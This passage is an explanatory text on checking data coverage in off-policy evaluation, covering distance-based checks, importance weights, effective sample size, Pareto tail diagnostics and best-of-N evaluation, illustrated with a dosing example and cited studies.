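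Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained a neural network to estimate such a distance. For a logged state, the network takes random actions as input and learns to predict their distance from the logged action. The best possible prediction is the average distance to the actions logged in that state, which can miss a gap between them. Suppose half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle ($-1$) and half steered right ($+1$). Driving straight ahead ($0$) and steering right both have an average distance of 1 from the logged actions, but the nearest-neighbour distance is 1 for driving straight and 0 for steering right.

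Li and colleagues set the threshold at the network's average output on the log and required the policy's average distance to stay below it. A limit on the average allows some decisions to lie far from the data if enough others lie close. That may be acceptable for a training rule, but a diagnostic has to find the distant decisions, so step 5 reports their share and location.

### When a small distance misleads

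A nearby outcome is useful only if outcomes change gradually. Suppose a drug helps 70% of patients at doses up to 5.0 mg but becomes toxic just above that, and the log contains no doses above 5.0 mg. A proposed dose of 5.1 mg is very close to the data and would pass most distance thresholds. The distance calculation cannot reveal the toxicity, so a clinician or pharmacologist has to identify it.

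The usual assumption is that the outcome is *Lipschitz*, meaning it changes by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance. In the two-patient example, if the recovery rate changes by at most 0.5 per unit of dose, the 0.8 difference in dose can change it by up to 0.4. Shrinking the dose axis by a factor of ten does not reduce this figure, because the outcome can then change ten times as much per unit of the new scale.

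Li and colleagues proved a related result for learned value functions, using an idealised theory of very wide neural networks. The estimates for an unseen pair and the nearest logged pair can differ only by a limited amount, which grows with the distance between the pairs. At small distances, this limit grows with the square root of the distance, so halving the distance reduces the limit by only about 30%. Because the result limits only how much the estimate varies, the estimate can still be wrong if the true outcome changes abruptly.

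Their experiments tested such estimates on a problem with smooth outcomes, in which an agent moved along a line from −10 to 10 and the reward rose steadily towards the right end. The value estimates were fairly accurate between and near the logged pairs, but much less accurate far outside their range.

Distances also lose contrast when there are many features. With two independent, normally distributed features and 1,000 logged points, the nearest point is usually within about 0.1 of a typical query, while the average point is nearly 1.8 away. With 200 such features, the nearest is about 17 away and the average about 20, so the nearest point is hardly more similar to the query than a random one. Real features are correlated, which reduces the problem, but irrelevant measurements make it worse.

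Some evidence links greater distance from the log to poor performance. Ran and colleagues retrained four other offline algorithms on a Hopper log and tested them every 100 training steps. When the policies earned more reward, the pairs they visited were on average closer to the log. This does not show that distance caused the failures, because a robot that falls over will also reach unfamiliar states. Ran and colleagues also measured the distances during new simulated runs, not on the log. For scheduling, van Remmerden and colleagues' results with a local density measure suggested a similar relationship, but it could have been due to chance.

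### The distance-ratio check in OTROPE

Measuring distance is an especially acute problem for language models, because two answers almost never match word for word. Here the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used human labels for other models' answers to estimate how often people would prefer a target model's answers to those of a set of opponents. It converted each comparison into an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Five small language models then judged the target's answers. The method used the labelled comparisons to help correct the judges' errors, giving more weight to comparisons closer to the target's answers.

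The method assumes that the labelled data cover the region of embedding space where the target's answers lie. Xiang and colleagues note that no finite sample can prove this, but they checked how plausible it was. For each target answer, they divided the distance to the nearest logged answer by the distance to the nearest other target answer. A ratio near 1 means the log is about as dense around the target's answers as the target sample is.

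The check was applied to two human preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. The mixed target combines answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human-written answers. The last column gives the average absolute error in the estimated win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two ways of combining the five judges.

| Target | To the log | To other target answers | Ratio | Ratio above 2 | Error |
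|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.98 | 0% | 0.029–0.049 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Chatbot Arena | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.98 | 0% | 0.010–0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 0.955 | 0.163 | 5.85 | 94.2% | 0.088–0.103 |
| Mixed, RewardBench 2 | 0.936 | 0.164 | 5.71 | 94.1% | 0.066–0.071 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that coverage is weaker on RewardBench 2, which fits the larger errors there. But two collections are not much evidence for a relationship between coverage and error, and they differ in other ways, including which models produced the logged answers. OTROPE had the lowest average error of the methods compared on RewardBench 2, but its results varied a lot between runs. In one comparison for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average error was 0.022 lower than the next-best method's, while the standard deviation across ten runs was 0.077.

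The ratios are high mostly because their denominators are small. Target answers on RewardBench 2 are only about 10% farther from the log than those on Chatbot Arena, but they are more than five times closer to each other. One possible reason is that the same target answer appears against several opponents. The embedding of a comparison joins the target's answer to the opponent's, so these rows would share half their numbers and be near-copies, like consecutive rows from one patient. Leaving out all comparisons with the same prompt when calculating the denominator would show how much this repetition raises the ratio.

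A ratio near 1 must also be interpreted carefully. The Chatbot Arena log has about 1,600 labelled answers, compared with about 1,000 sampled from the target. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the 2,048-number embeddings behave as if they had about 24 dimensions. With 24 dimensions, the difference in sample size would produce a ratio of about 0.98 even if the logged and target answers came from the same distribution. So the check detected essentially no difference between GPT-4's answers and those of Koala-13B, the much weaker model that produced the log.

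However, the judges' majority vote had a different average error on each model's answers. When Xiang and colleagues corrected the vote by its average error on Koala's answers, without weighting by distance, the estimate for GPT-4 was still off by 0.124. A healthy distance ratio therefore did not mean that the logged answers could simply stand in for the new ones.

A learned embedding can place actions with different effects close together. For example, "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character and may have similar embeddings, but the second dose could be fatal. Xiang and colleagues' proof that their estimate converges assumes that the judges' errors depend only on the embedding and change smoothly across it. This assumption fails if the embedding merges answers on which the judges make different errors.

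Their sensitivity tests on Chatbot Arena show how much the representation can matter. The table gives the error with the judges' majority vote, which does not itself use the embeddings.

| Representation used for distances | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neural embedding reduced to 128 numbers | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Neural embedding reduced to 64 numbers | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| Frequencies of words and two-word phrases | 0.114 | 0.007 |
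| No weighting by distance | 0.124 | 0.108 |

With 64 numbers, distance weighting was almost useless for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Word frequencies gave the best result for that model but hardly helped for GPT-4. These are errors in the estimate, not in the ratio check, but both depend on the same distances. Keeping more numbers also means that the part of the theoretical error bound that depends on the number of labels shrinks more slowly as labels are added. In 24 dimensions, halving that part would take about 17 million times as many labels, though actual errors may shrink faster than the bound.

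### Good actions that strict rules reject

Overly strict checks reject good actions that lie between logged ones. If clinicians gave doses of 4.9 and 5.2 mg, a rule that accepts only logged doses will flag 5.0 mg. The analyst may then discard a better policy because of a gap that hardly matters.

Ran and colleagues tested this in a simple task where an agent on a line has to move right to reach a goal at the far end. Their hardest log contains 100 decisions at each whole-number position. At even positions, every logged move goes left, and at odd positions only one in 100 goes right. A check that requires at least one exact match would reject moving right from any even position. Their method can borrow the action from a neighbouring odd position, and it reached the goal in all 50 test runs. Two methods that keep the policy closer to the actions logged in each state failed. Borrowing worked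 because a step to the right has the same effect everywhere. The log can't confirm this, because it contains no moves right from even positions and would be the same if those moves led to disaster.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in a simulated maze. They removed the data from two small areas on the main route to the destination, both close to the remaining trajectories. Three leading offline algorithms then performed very badly.

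*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of rule for keeping a learned policy near the data. Density rules keep the learned policy's probabilities close to the logging policy's, which limits improvement when the logging policy is poor. Sample rules allow only the actions logged in the same state. Support rules allow every action whose logging probability is above a small threshold. Mao and colleagues consider support rules the least restrictive, but applying them usually requires an accurate model of the logging policy.

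Their alternative is a *neighbourhood constraint*, which allows any action within a distance $\epsilon$ of an action logged in the same state. They prove that these neighbourhoods can approximate the logging policy's support without a model of it. The theorem considers one fixed state and assumes that its $n$ logged actions are independent draws from the logging policy. It also assumes that the support is closed and bounded and has no very thin parts: a ball of small radius $r$ around any supported action must have probability at least $C_0 r^d$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $C_0$ is a positive constant. Then, if $\epsilon$ is small enough and

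$$n \ge \frac{1}{C_0(\epsilon/2)^d}\left(\log \mathcal{N} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

the union of the neighbourhoods differs from the support by at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover the support, and the difference is the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap from a point in either set to the other set.

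For doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 106 logged doses *in the same state*. With six action dimensions, the factor $(2/\epsilon)^d$ alone rises from 20 to 64 million. A log with continuous states usually has only one action for each exact state, so the theorem does not directly justify a check on such a log. The analyst has to pool nearby states and assume that their supports are similar. Decisions by the same clinician may also not be independent.

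The theorem concerns which actions the logging policy could have taken, not how well they work. For values, Mao and colleagues use the same kind of bound on neural network estimates as Li and colleagues. They also show that if a small change in action causes only a small change in the next state, a policy that obeys the constraint visits states similar to those visited by some policy restricted to logged actions. The difference between the states visited is at most $\gamma K_P \epsilon / (2(1-\gamma))$, where $K_P$ measures how sensitive the next state is to the action. This difference is measured on a scale that cannot exceed 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K_P = 1$, the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.02.

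In the algorithm itself, Mao and colleagues vary the radius. Logged actions that seem better than the others in their state get small neighbourhoods, and those that seem worse get large ones, so the learner searches more widely around poor decisions. This suits learning, but a coverage check should not vary the radius this way, because a poor result at one dose is no reason to trust the log farther from that dose.

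The algorithm, ANQ, was tested on D4RL, a standard set of logs from simulated tasks. The scores below are totals over all tasks in each group. Each robot-movement task gives about 100 points for expert performance, and each maze task gives 100 for reaching the goal every time.

| Algorithm | Type of rule | 15 robot-movement tasks | 6 maze tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Density | 1,010.2 | 218.0 |
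| IQL | Sample | 1,033.1 | 392.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 1,139.9 | 359.6 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 1,194.5 | 441.6 |

ANQ's advantage grew when Mao and colleagues mixed more random decisions into expert data and when they removed more of the maze data, though it did not win every task. The algorithms differ in much more than the type of rule, so we can't tell from the totals how much the neighbourhoods contributed.

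Varying the size of the neighbourhoods within ANQ is a more direct test. Very small neighbourhoods make it behave roughly like an algorithm restricted to logged actions, while unlimited ones remove the constraint. Performance first improved as the neighbourhoods grew, then got worse, and in some runs the value estimates grew without limit. So a strict rule rejected useful actions, and a loose one allowed the extrapolation errors that the rule was meant to prevent. The best size varied between tasks, and Mao and colleagues found it by running the learned policies in the simulator. Before widening the accepted distance, an analyst who has only the log needs some other reason to believe that nearby actions have similar effects.

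## What do importance ratios show about coverage?

An importance ratio compares how likely the new policy and the logging policy are to take the same logged action. Calculating it requires the logging policy's probabilities but, unlike a nearest-neighbour check, no measure of distance. The ratios are the weights in the simplest form of off-policy evaluation, so their spread shows how much of the log contributes to evaluating the new policy.

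### The weighted estimate

Let $q(s,a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s)$ the share of decisions made in that state. The value of the target policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a).$$

The logged actions came from $\pi_0$, not $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, q(s,a),$$

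which is the logging policy's average of the reward times the ratio. An analyst with $n$ logged decisions can therefore use the estimate

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

In the running example, policy A gives every mild patient the medium dose, while the clinicians gave it to one in four. Each of those 200 patients has a weight of 4, so together they stand in for all 800 mild patients. (Over a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios.)

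The positivity condition, which the division requires, is that $\pi_0(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$. Without it, some of the target policy's decisions have no logged counterpart and drop out of the estimate. Suppose the clinicians never gave severe patients the low dose, and that its recovery rates are 90% for mild and 50% for severe patients, as before. Policy B's true value is still 0.82, but the weighted estimate averages $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, as if no severe patient would recover.

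Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) note that this *self-normalised* estimate typically varies much less. Here it would be close to 0.90, the value we would expect if severe patients did as well as mild ones.

### Reading a histogram of ratios

In the original log, where two severe patients did receive the low dose, the two policies have these weights:

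| Weight | Rows, policy A | Share of weight | Rows, policy B | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0% | 438 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 160 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.43 | 0 | 0% | 560 | 80% |
| 4 | 200 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 20% |

The rows at zero are decisions that the target policy would never make. Policy A has more of them than policy B, but a large number doesn't by itself mean that coverage is poor. If a log contains ten equally common actions and the policy always picks the same one, 90% of the rows will have zero weight, but in a log of a million rows the other 100,000 may be enough.

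A ratio near one means that both policies make the decision about equally often. If every ratio is one, the weighted estimate is the average logged reward. The right tail contains decisions that the target policy favours and the logging policy rarely made. Only two patients are in Policy B's tail, but they account for a fifth of the total weight.

The two patients would be easy to miss on an ordinary chart. A bar for two rows is invisible beside one for 560, and on an axis from 0 to 100 the weights of 1.25 and 4 almost coincide. A logarithmic axis spreads out the small weights and puts a ratio of 10 as far from 1 as a ratio of 0.1. It cannot show zero, so the number of zero weights has to be reported separately. Plotting each bar's share of the total weight, as well as its number of rows, makes the two patients visible.

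Separate histograms for mild and severe patients would show that policy B's large weights all belong to severe patients, which a pooled histogram can't show. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which deals with language models scored by automated judges, similarly recommends a heatmap of log weights by judge score to find where overlap is poor.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size condenses the spread of the weights into one number:

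$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Both policies' weights add up to 1,000. For policy A, the squared weights add up to $200 \times 4^2 + 160 \times 1.25^2 = 3{,}450$, so the ESS is about 290. For policy B, the squared weights add up to about 21,143, so the ESS is about 47. Policy B has the lower ESS even though it matches more logged decisions than policy A (562 against 360), because two of its rows account for 20,000 of the 21,143.

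Let $\bar w$ be the mean weight and CV the coefficient of variation, which is the weights' standard deviation divided by their mean. The mean squared weight equals the squared mean plus the variance, or $\bar w^2(1 + \text{CV}^2)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} = \frac{\bar w^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{1+\text{CV}^2}.$$

The CV is about 1.57 for policy A and 4.49 for policy B. The ESS ranges from 1, when a single row has all the weight, to $n$, when all rows have equal weight.

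The expected squared weight under the logging policy is also the average ratio over the target policy's decisions, because multiplying $\pi_0$ by $w$ gives $\pi$. For policy B this average is $0.8 \times 1.43 + 0.2 \times 100 \approx 21.1$. Severe patients contribute 20 of the 21.1, so they account for most of the loss in effective sample size.

Calculating the ESS by group is even more informative. Policy B has an ESS of 560 for mild patients and 2 for severe ones, so the overall figure of 47 describes neither group. Policy A has an ESS of 200 for mild patients and 160 for severe ones.

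*Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) reports such a breakdown for 1,820 students, of whom 196 did not submit their first work early. Weighting each student by one over the estimated probability of what they did gave an ESS of about 510 overall, but only 134 for the 196 who did not submit early. Any estimate of what would happen if nobody submitted early therefore rests on the equivalent of about 134 students. The largest weight was 38.64, for a student with an estimated 2.6% chance of not submitting early. Another scheme, which gives most weight to students who were reasonably likely to do either, raised the smaller group's ESS to 192, but it also changed the question, because the result then applied mainly to students whose choice was hard to predict.

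Some weights combine several corrections, such as one for treatment choice and another for people who dropped out of the study. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a separate effective sample size (ESS) for each correction, so readers can see which one reduces it.

### What the approximation assumes

If the weights are fixed and the outcomes are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the self-normalised estimate has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2 = \sigma^2/\text{ESS}$, the same as a plain average of ESS outcomes. This is why ESS is called a sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) calls this case far from realistic, because actual weights are random and usually related to the outcomes they multiply.

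The underlying definition is a ratio of variances: $n$ times the variance of a plain average of $n$ outcomes under the target policy, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert reconstruct how the familiar formula follows from it. The derivation ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate, which can matter in small samples. It assumes independent draws from one logging policy, whereas real logs often pool several. It also uses two approximations based on Taylor expansions, one of which drops the term

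$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[(w - \mathbb{E}_\pi[w])\,(r - V)^2\right].$$

That term is zero if the weights are unrelated to how far outcomes are from the policy's average. The next table shows its effect for policy B. The values in the last column come from the definition and the standard large-sample approximation for the variance of the weighted estimate.

| Outcome under the low dose | Mild | Severe | ESS by the formula | ESS by the definition |
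|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, equal rates | 50% | 50% | 47 | 47 |
| Recovery, unequal rates | 90% | 50% | 47 | 21 |
| A side effect | 50% | 1% | 47 | 67 |

The effective sample size (ESS) is 47 in every case because its formula doesn't include outcomes. With unequal recovery rates, it overstates the precision because the heavily weighted severe patients have more variable results. It understates the precision for the side effect. The same log can therefore be better for estimating one outcome than another, and we can't tell which from the ESS.

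In Elvira and colleagues' examples, the formula always overestimated the true value when the target and logging distributions were bell curves with different centres, and the error grew as the centres moved farther apart. When the curves had different widths, the formula sometimes underestimated the true value. A low ESS therefore doesn't prove that an estimate has failed, although many analysts treat it as proof.

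A log can miss rare events even when the target and logging policies are identical, in which case every weight is one and the ESS equals $n$. If a fatal reaction occurs in one patient in 10,000, a log of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of containing no case. The log covers every decision the policy makes, but it has too few patients to estimate that risk reliably.

### Including the rewards

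Elvira and colleagues propose putting the rewards into the formula, as Jeunen and colleagues also do, following a textbook by the statistician Art Owen:

$$\text{ESS}_r = \frac{1}{\sum_i \tilde w_i^2}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i |r_i|}{\sum_j w_j |r_j|}.$$

This measures whether a few rows dominate the weighted sum of rewards, not just the sum of weights. If the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, only patients who recovered contribute to the weighted sum of rewards.

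The result therefore depends on how the analyst scores the outcome. Suppose 504 of the 560 mild patients on the low dose recover. If one of the two severe patients also recovers, policy B's reward-specific ESS is about 61. If neither does, the two heavily weighted rows contribute nothing to the formula and the ESS rises to 504. Scoring those same records with 1 for failure to recover and 0 for recovery gives about 4. The self-normalised estimates of recovery and failure add up to one, so they carry the same information, and the difference between 504 and 4 comes entirely from the scoring. An analyst who reports the reward-specific ESS should calculate it both ways, or at least report it alongside the ordinary ESS.

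Jeunen and colleagues use these measures to widen confidence intervals. They replace the sample size $n$ with $1 + n(\text{ESS}-1)/\text{ESS}$, which on synthetic data cut the sample needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60. The correction is large only when the ESS is very small. For policy B, with an ESS of 47, it reduces the sample size used in the calculation from 1,000 to about 980.

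### The mean weight, the largest weight and the tail

If positivity holds and the logging probabilities are right, the weights average one over repeated logs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w] = \sum_s p(s)\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid s)>0} \pi(a \mid s) = 1.$$

When some of the target policy's actions have no support, the expected mean weight falls below one by exactly the share of decisions involved. If no severe patient could receive the low dose, policy B's mean weight would be about 0.8. Checking the mean weight also detects wrong probabilities in the log. If the log recorded a probability of 0.5 for the medium dose in mild patients, but the true probability was 0.25, policy A's weights for those patients would be 2 instead of 4, and its mean weight would be 0.6.

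How close the mean weight should be to one depends on the spread of the weights. With known logging probabilities and 1,000 rows, the mean weight has a standard error of about 0.05 for policy A and 0.14 for policy B. A gap that affects 1% of patients lowers the mean only to 0.99, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in a log of this size.

Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, note that no precise rule exists for rejecting an estimate based on its mean weight. They instead reject estimates whose ESS is below 1% of $n$, a threshold they take from Owen. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study, cites a minimum of 10%. Policy B's 4.7% meets the 1% threshold but not the 10% one.

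The largest weight's share of the total is easier to interpret. It is 0.4% for policy A and 10% for policy B, so whether one patient recovers changes policy B's estimated recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The reciprocal of this share, which Jeunen and colleagues include among their measures, can serve as a stricter effective sample size. It is 250 for policy A and 10 for policy B.

None of these numbers can show that the variance of the weights is infinite, because the ESS of any finite log lies between 1 and $n$. The variance can be infinite when actions are continuous. Suppose the target policy's doses and the logged doses follow normal distributions with the same mean, but the logged doses have a smaller standard deviation. The ratio then grows without limit as doses become more extreme. If the logged standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's, the variance of the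 ratio is infinite, and the log may not yet contain an extremely large weight.

Tail measures try to detect this from the large weights that did appear. The *Pareto k* diagnostic fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest ratios and reports its shape parameter $k$, which is higher for heavier tails. According to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the fit uses the largest $\min(n/5,\, 3\sqrt{n})$ ratios, or about 95 in a log of 1,000. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) interprets the result as follows:

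- below 1/3, weighted estimates are very stable;
- below 1/2, the variance of the ratios is finite;
- from 1/2 to about 0.7, estimates are still usable if the fitted curve replaces the largest weights;
- above 0.7, estimates and their error bars are unreliable;
- from 1 upwards, the ratios do not even have a finite mean.

In the bell-curve example, $k$ is one minus the squared ratio of the logged doses' standard deviation to the target's. If the logged standard deviation is half the target's, $k$ is 0.75. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends calculating $k$ for the reward times the importance ratio, for the same reason that an ESS may include rewards.

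The diagnostic needs many different ratios in the tail. Policy B's 95 largest weights are two values of 100 and 93 values of 1.43, so no smooth curve fits them well. A large $k$ is a warning, but *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that an approximation with a large $k$ is not always useless.

### Estimated, deterministic and continuous logging policies

In a hospital log, the analyst has to estimate the denominators of the ratios. The running example uses each dose's share within its severity group, which happens to equal the true probability. If chance had put a different number of severe patients on the low dose, policy B's ESS would have depended on whether the analyst knew the true probability of 0.01 or estimated it from the log:

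| Severe patients on the low dose | ESS, probability known | ESS, probability estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 24 |
| 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 | 35 | 90 |

With the known probability, each additional patient adds a weight of 100, so the ESS falls as relevant evidence accumulates. The ESS rises when the probability is estimated, because the patients then share a fixed total weight of 200. The ESS from the estimated probability reflects the amount of relevant evidence better here, but it varies almost fourfold between logs that could easily have come from the same clinicians.

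With more complex states, the estimate also depends on the model. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) compared ways of predicting which of 25 treatment combinations doctors chose for patients with sepsis. A logistic regression predicted the choice correctly 38% of the time and a random forest 62%. The logistic regression also gave noticeably different estimates of the value of new policies.

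A *deterministic* logging policy always takes the same action in the same state. If a program had always given mild patients the low dose and severe patients the high dose, policy A's weights would be 1 for the 200 severe patients and 0 for everyone else. The mean weight of 0.2 would correctly show that the log covers a fifth of policy A's decisions. Reweighting cannot recover the outcomes of the other decisions, which is why Jeunen and colleagues say that a logging policy should be random.

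Someone who does not know the program's rule may miss the problem. A model fitted with fewer features than the program used will produce probabilities between 0 and 1 and ratios that look ordinary. The apparent randomness then comes from the missing features, which may also affect the outcome.

Adding a little randomness to a fixed rule can still leave a low ESS for a new policy that often departs from the rule. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Microsoft that usually took its preferred action and otherwise picked at random. With 20 actions and random picks 10% of the time, each action other than the preferred one has a probability of 0.005. Suppose a new policy chooses the preferred action in half of all cases and some other action in the rest. Logged decisions that match one of those other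 choices get a weight of about 200. The mean squared weight over the whole log is about 100, so the ESS is about 1% of the log's size.

Karampatziakis and colleagues got more precise estimates by randomising mainly among plausible actions. They also trained new policies to stay close to the logging policy, which raised the effective sample size up to fivefold with little effect on the average reward. Policies trained this way are easier to evaluate partly because they change fewer decisions.

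Even a random logging policy can fail to match its recorded probabilities. One bot derived its random numbers from the user's identifier and the question, so that a repeated question would get the same answer. When the identifier suddenly went blank for a large fraction of the data, the offline estimates stopped matching the live results. The bot's team then added statistical tests to catch such faults.

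For continuous actions, the ratio compares probability densities instead of probabilities. This works directly if both policies are random, as in the method of Zenati and colleagues. A policy that always gives a 5 mg dose has no ordinary density, and almost no logged dose will match it exactly. Jeunen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, kernel smoothing, which spreads the target dose over a small range.

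The width of that range largely determines the ESS. Suppose 1,000 logged doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg and the target is 5 mg. Accepting doses within 0.1 mg of the target leaves about 20 rows with equal weights, so the ESS is about 20. Accepting doses within 1 mg raises the ESS to about 200, but the estimate is then for a policy that gives anything from 4 to 6 mg. Jeunen and colleagues suggest plotting the estimate at several widths to show how much it depends on the width.

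### Best-of-N sampling

In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model generates $N$ candidate answers and a separate scoring model picks one, which can often give better answers than generating only one. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates this method from logs that contain one ordinary answer per prompt and whether that answer was correct. The logging policy is the model's ordinary sampling, and the target policy is best-of-N.

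Many commercial models do not reveal the probability of a whole answer, but the ratio doesn't require it. Let $F$ be the probability that another answer from the model scores lower than the logged one. If exact repeats are rare, the logged answer can be any of the $N$ candidates, and it wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower. The ratio is therefore approximately

$$w = N F^{N-1},$$

and the analyst can estimate $F$ by generating more answers to the same prompt and scoring them. The largest possible weight is $N$. Since $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, and

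$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{2N-1}{N^2} \approx \frac{2}{N}.$$

So each doubling of $N$ roughly halves the effective sample size (ESS), even though the model could have produced any of the winning answers in a single attempt. Schweisthal and colleagues had 3,973 logged prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With $N=1$ every weight is one, so the ESS is 3,973. With $N=256$ the formula gives an ESS of about 31, and they measured about 25. With $N=512$ the ESS was about 10, and 99.5% of the prompts had a weight of zero.

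They compared three estimates at $N=256$ for six combinations of language model and scoring model. The first averages a reward model's predictions of correctness, without weights. The second is the weighted average of logged results. The third, the *doubly robust* estimate, starts from the predictions and uses weighted logged results to correct their errors. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and the intervals should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time.

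| Estimate | Typical error | Width of interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.013–0.097 | 0.001–0.007 | 0% |
| Weighted average | 0.156–0.198 | 0.625–0.737 | 92–95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.040–0.102 | 0.134–0.364 | 75–90% |

The weighted average gives intervals that contain the true value as often as they should, but they are too wide to be very useful. The doubly robust intervals are narrower but miss the true value too often, which Schweisthal and colleagues attribute to weak overlap at large $N$. Predictions alone had the smallest typical error in all six cases, because the weighted corrections added more error through noise than they removed by reducing bias. But the intervals from predictions alone never contained the true value, and an analyst who didn't know that value could not have known how large the bias was.

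Low ESS also affected which $N$ the method chose. For Qwen3.5-4B with one of the scoring models, $N=1$ was best, because larger values favoured answers that scored well but were wrong. Choosing the $N$ with the highest doubly robust estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of the trials. A more cautious rule, which left $N$ at 1 unless a confidence bound showed an improvement, lowered that share to 14%. Adding $N=512$ to the options raised it to 33%.

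### Which cases carry the weight?

An ESS of 47 does not show who the influential patients are. In the running example, the analyst can read the records of the two severe patients on the low dose. The low dose may be a recording error, or the patients' doctors may have had an unusual reason for choosing it.

For larger logs, Matsson and Johansson propose using *prototypes*, a small set of real past cases chosen by the model that estimates the logging policy. The model predicts a doctor's action by comparing the patient with these cases in a learned representation. In their main example, it selects ten prototypes and uses only the two most similar to the patient for each prediction. A clinician can read the prototypes' histories and compare what the doctors usually did for such patients with what the target policy would do.

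They applied this to sepsis records and two target policies. One was the AI Clinician, a published policy learned from patient data, and the other never gives drugs. The weighted estimates suggested that both were better than the doctors, especially the no-drug policy. One prototype was a patient who had received aggressive treatment and was probably very ill. Doctors rarely left such patients untreated, so most of them dropped out of the no-drug estimate, which probably inflated it.

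The prototypes also showed where the AI Clinician's problems were. For one prototype, a fairly healthy patient whom doctors would usually leave untreated, it recommended intravenous fluids. Doctors rarely made this choice in the log, so the few matching patients received large weights. For two other prototypes, it recommended a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that the doctors never used for such patients. Importance weights can't reveal that gap because the log has no matching rows, but comparing the two policies' recommendations side by side does.

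Using prototypes makes the model more transparent but somewhat less accurate. The better of the two prototype models predicted 57% of the doctors' actions, against 62% for a comparable neural network without prototypes. In a simulator with rewards of −1 or 1 and sequences of 15 decisions, the average error in a policy's value was 0.46 with a simple prototype model and 0.40 with an ordinary network. Both errors are large on that scale, so the prototypes are more useful for finding out why an estimate is untrustworthy than for making it more precise.

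## Why does coverage shrink over a sequence of decisions?

The running example had one decision per patient. In intensive care, clinicians adjust treatment every few hours, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the next decision. This shrinks coverage in two ways. The importance ratios of successive decisions multiply, and few logged patients were treated from start to finish as the new policy would treat them. The new policy can also bring patients into states that the log hardly contains.

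### Multiplied ratios

For a trajectory of $T$ decisions, the importance weight is the product

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and clinicians choose that action 70% of the time. The chance that a logged patient's treatment matches the policy at all 13 decisions is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%. Over 20 decisions, it is about 0.08%. A log of 1,000 patients would contain, on average, about ten full matches with 13 decisions and fewer than one with 20. With 13 decisions, each matching patient has an importance weight of about 103, and all other patients have a weight of zero.

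Policies that randomise lose coverage in the same way, though often more slowly. If the weights at each decision have an effective sample size (ESS) of 90% of the log and are independent across decisions, the ESS for whole trajectories of 13 decisions is about 25% of the log.

The patients who remain also tend to be unusual. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients have 4 decisions and half have 22, which again averages 13. With 70% agreement at each decision, about 120 of the short trajectories match but on average only 0.2 of the long ones do, so the estimate describes patients with short stays.

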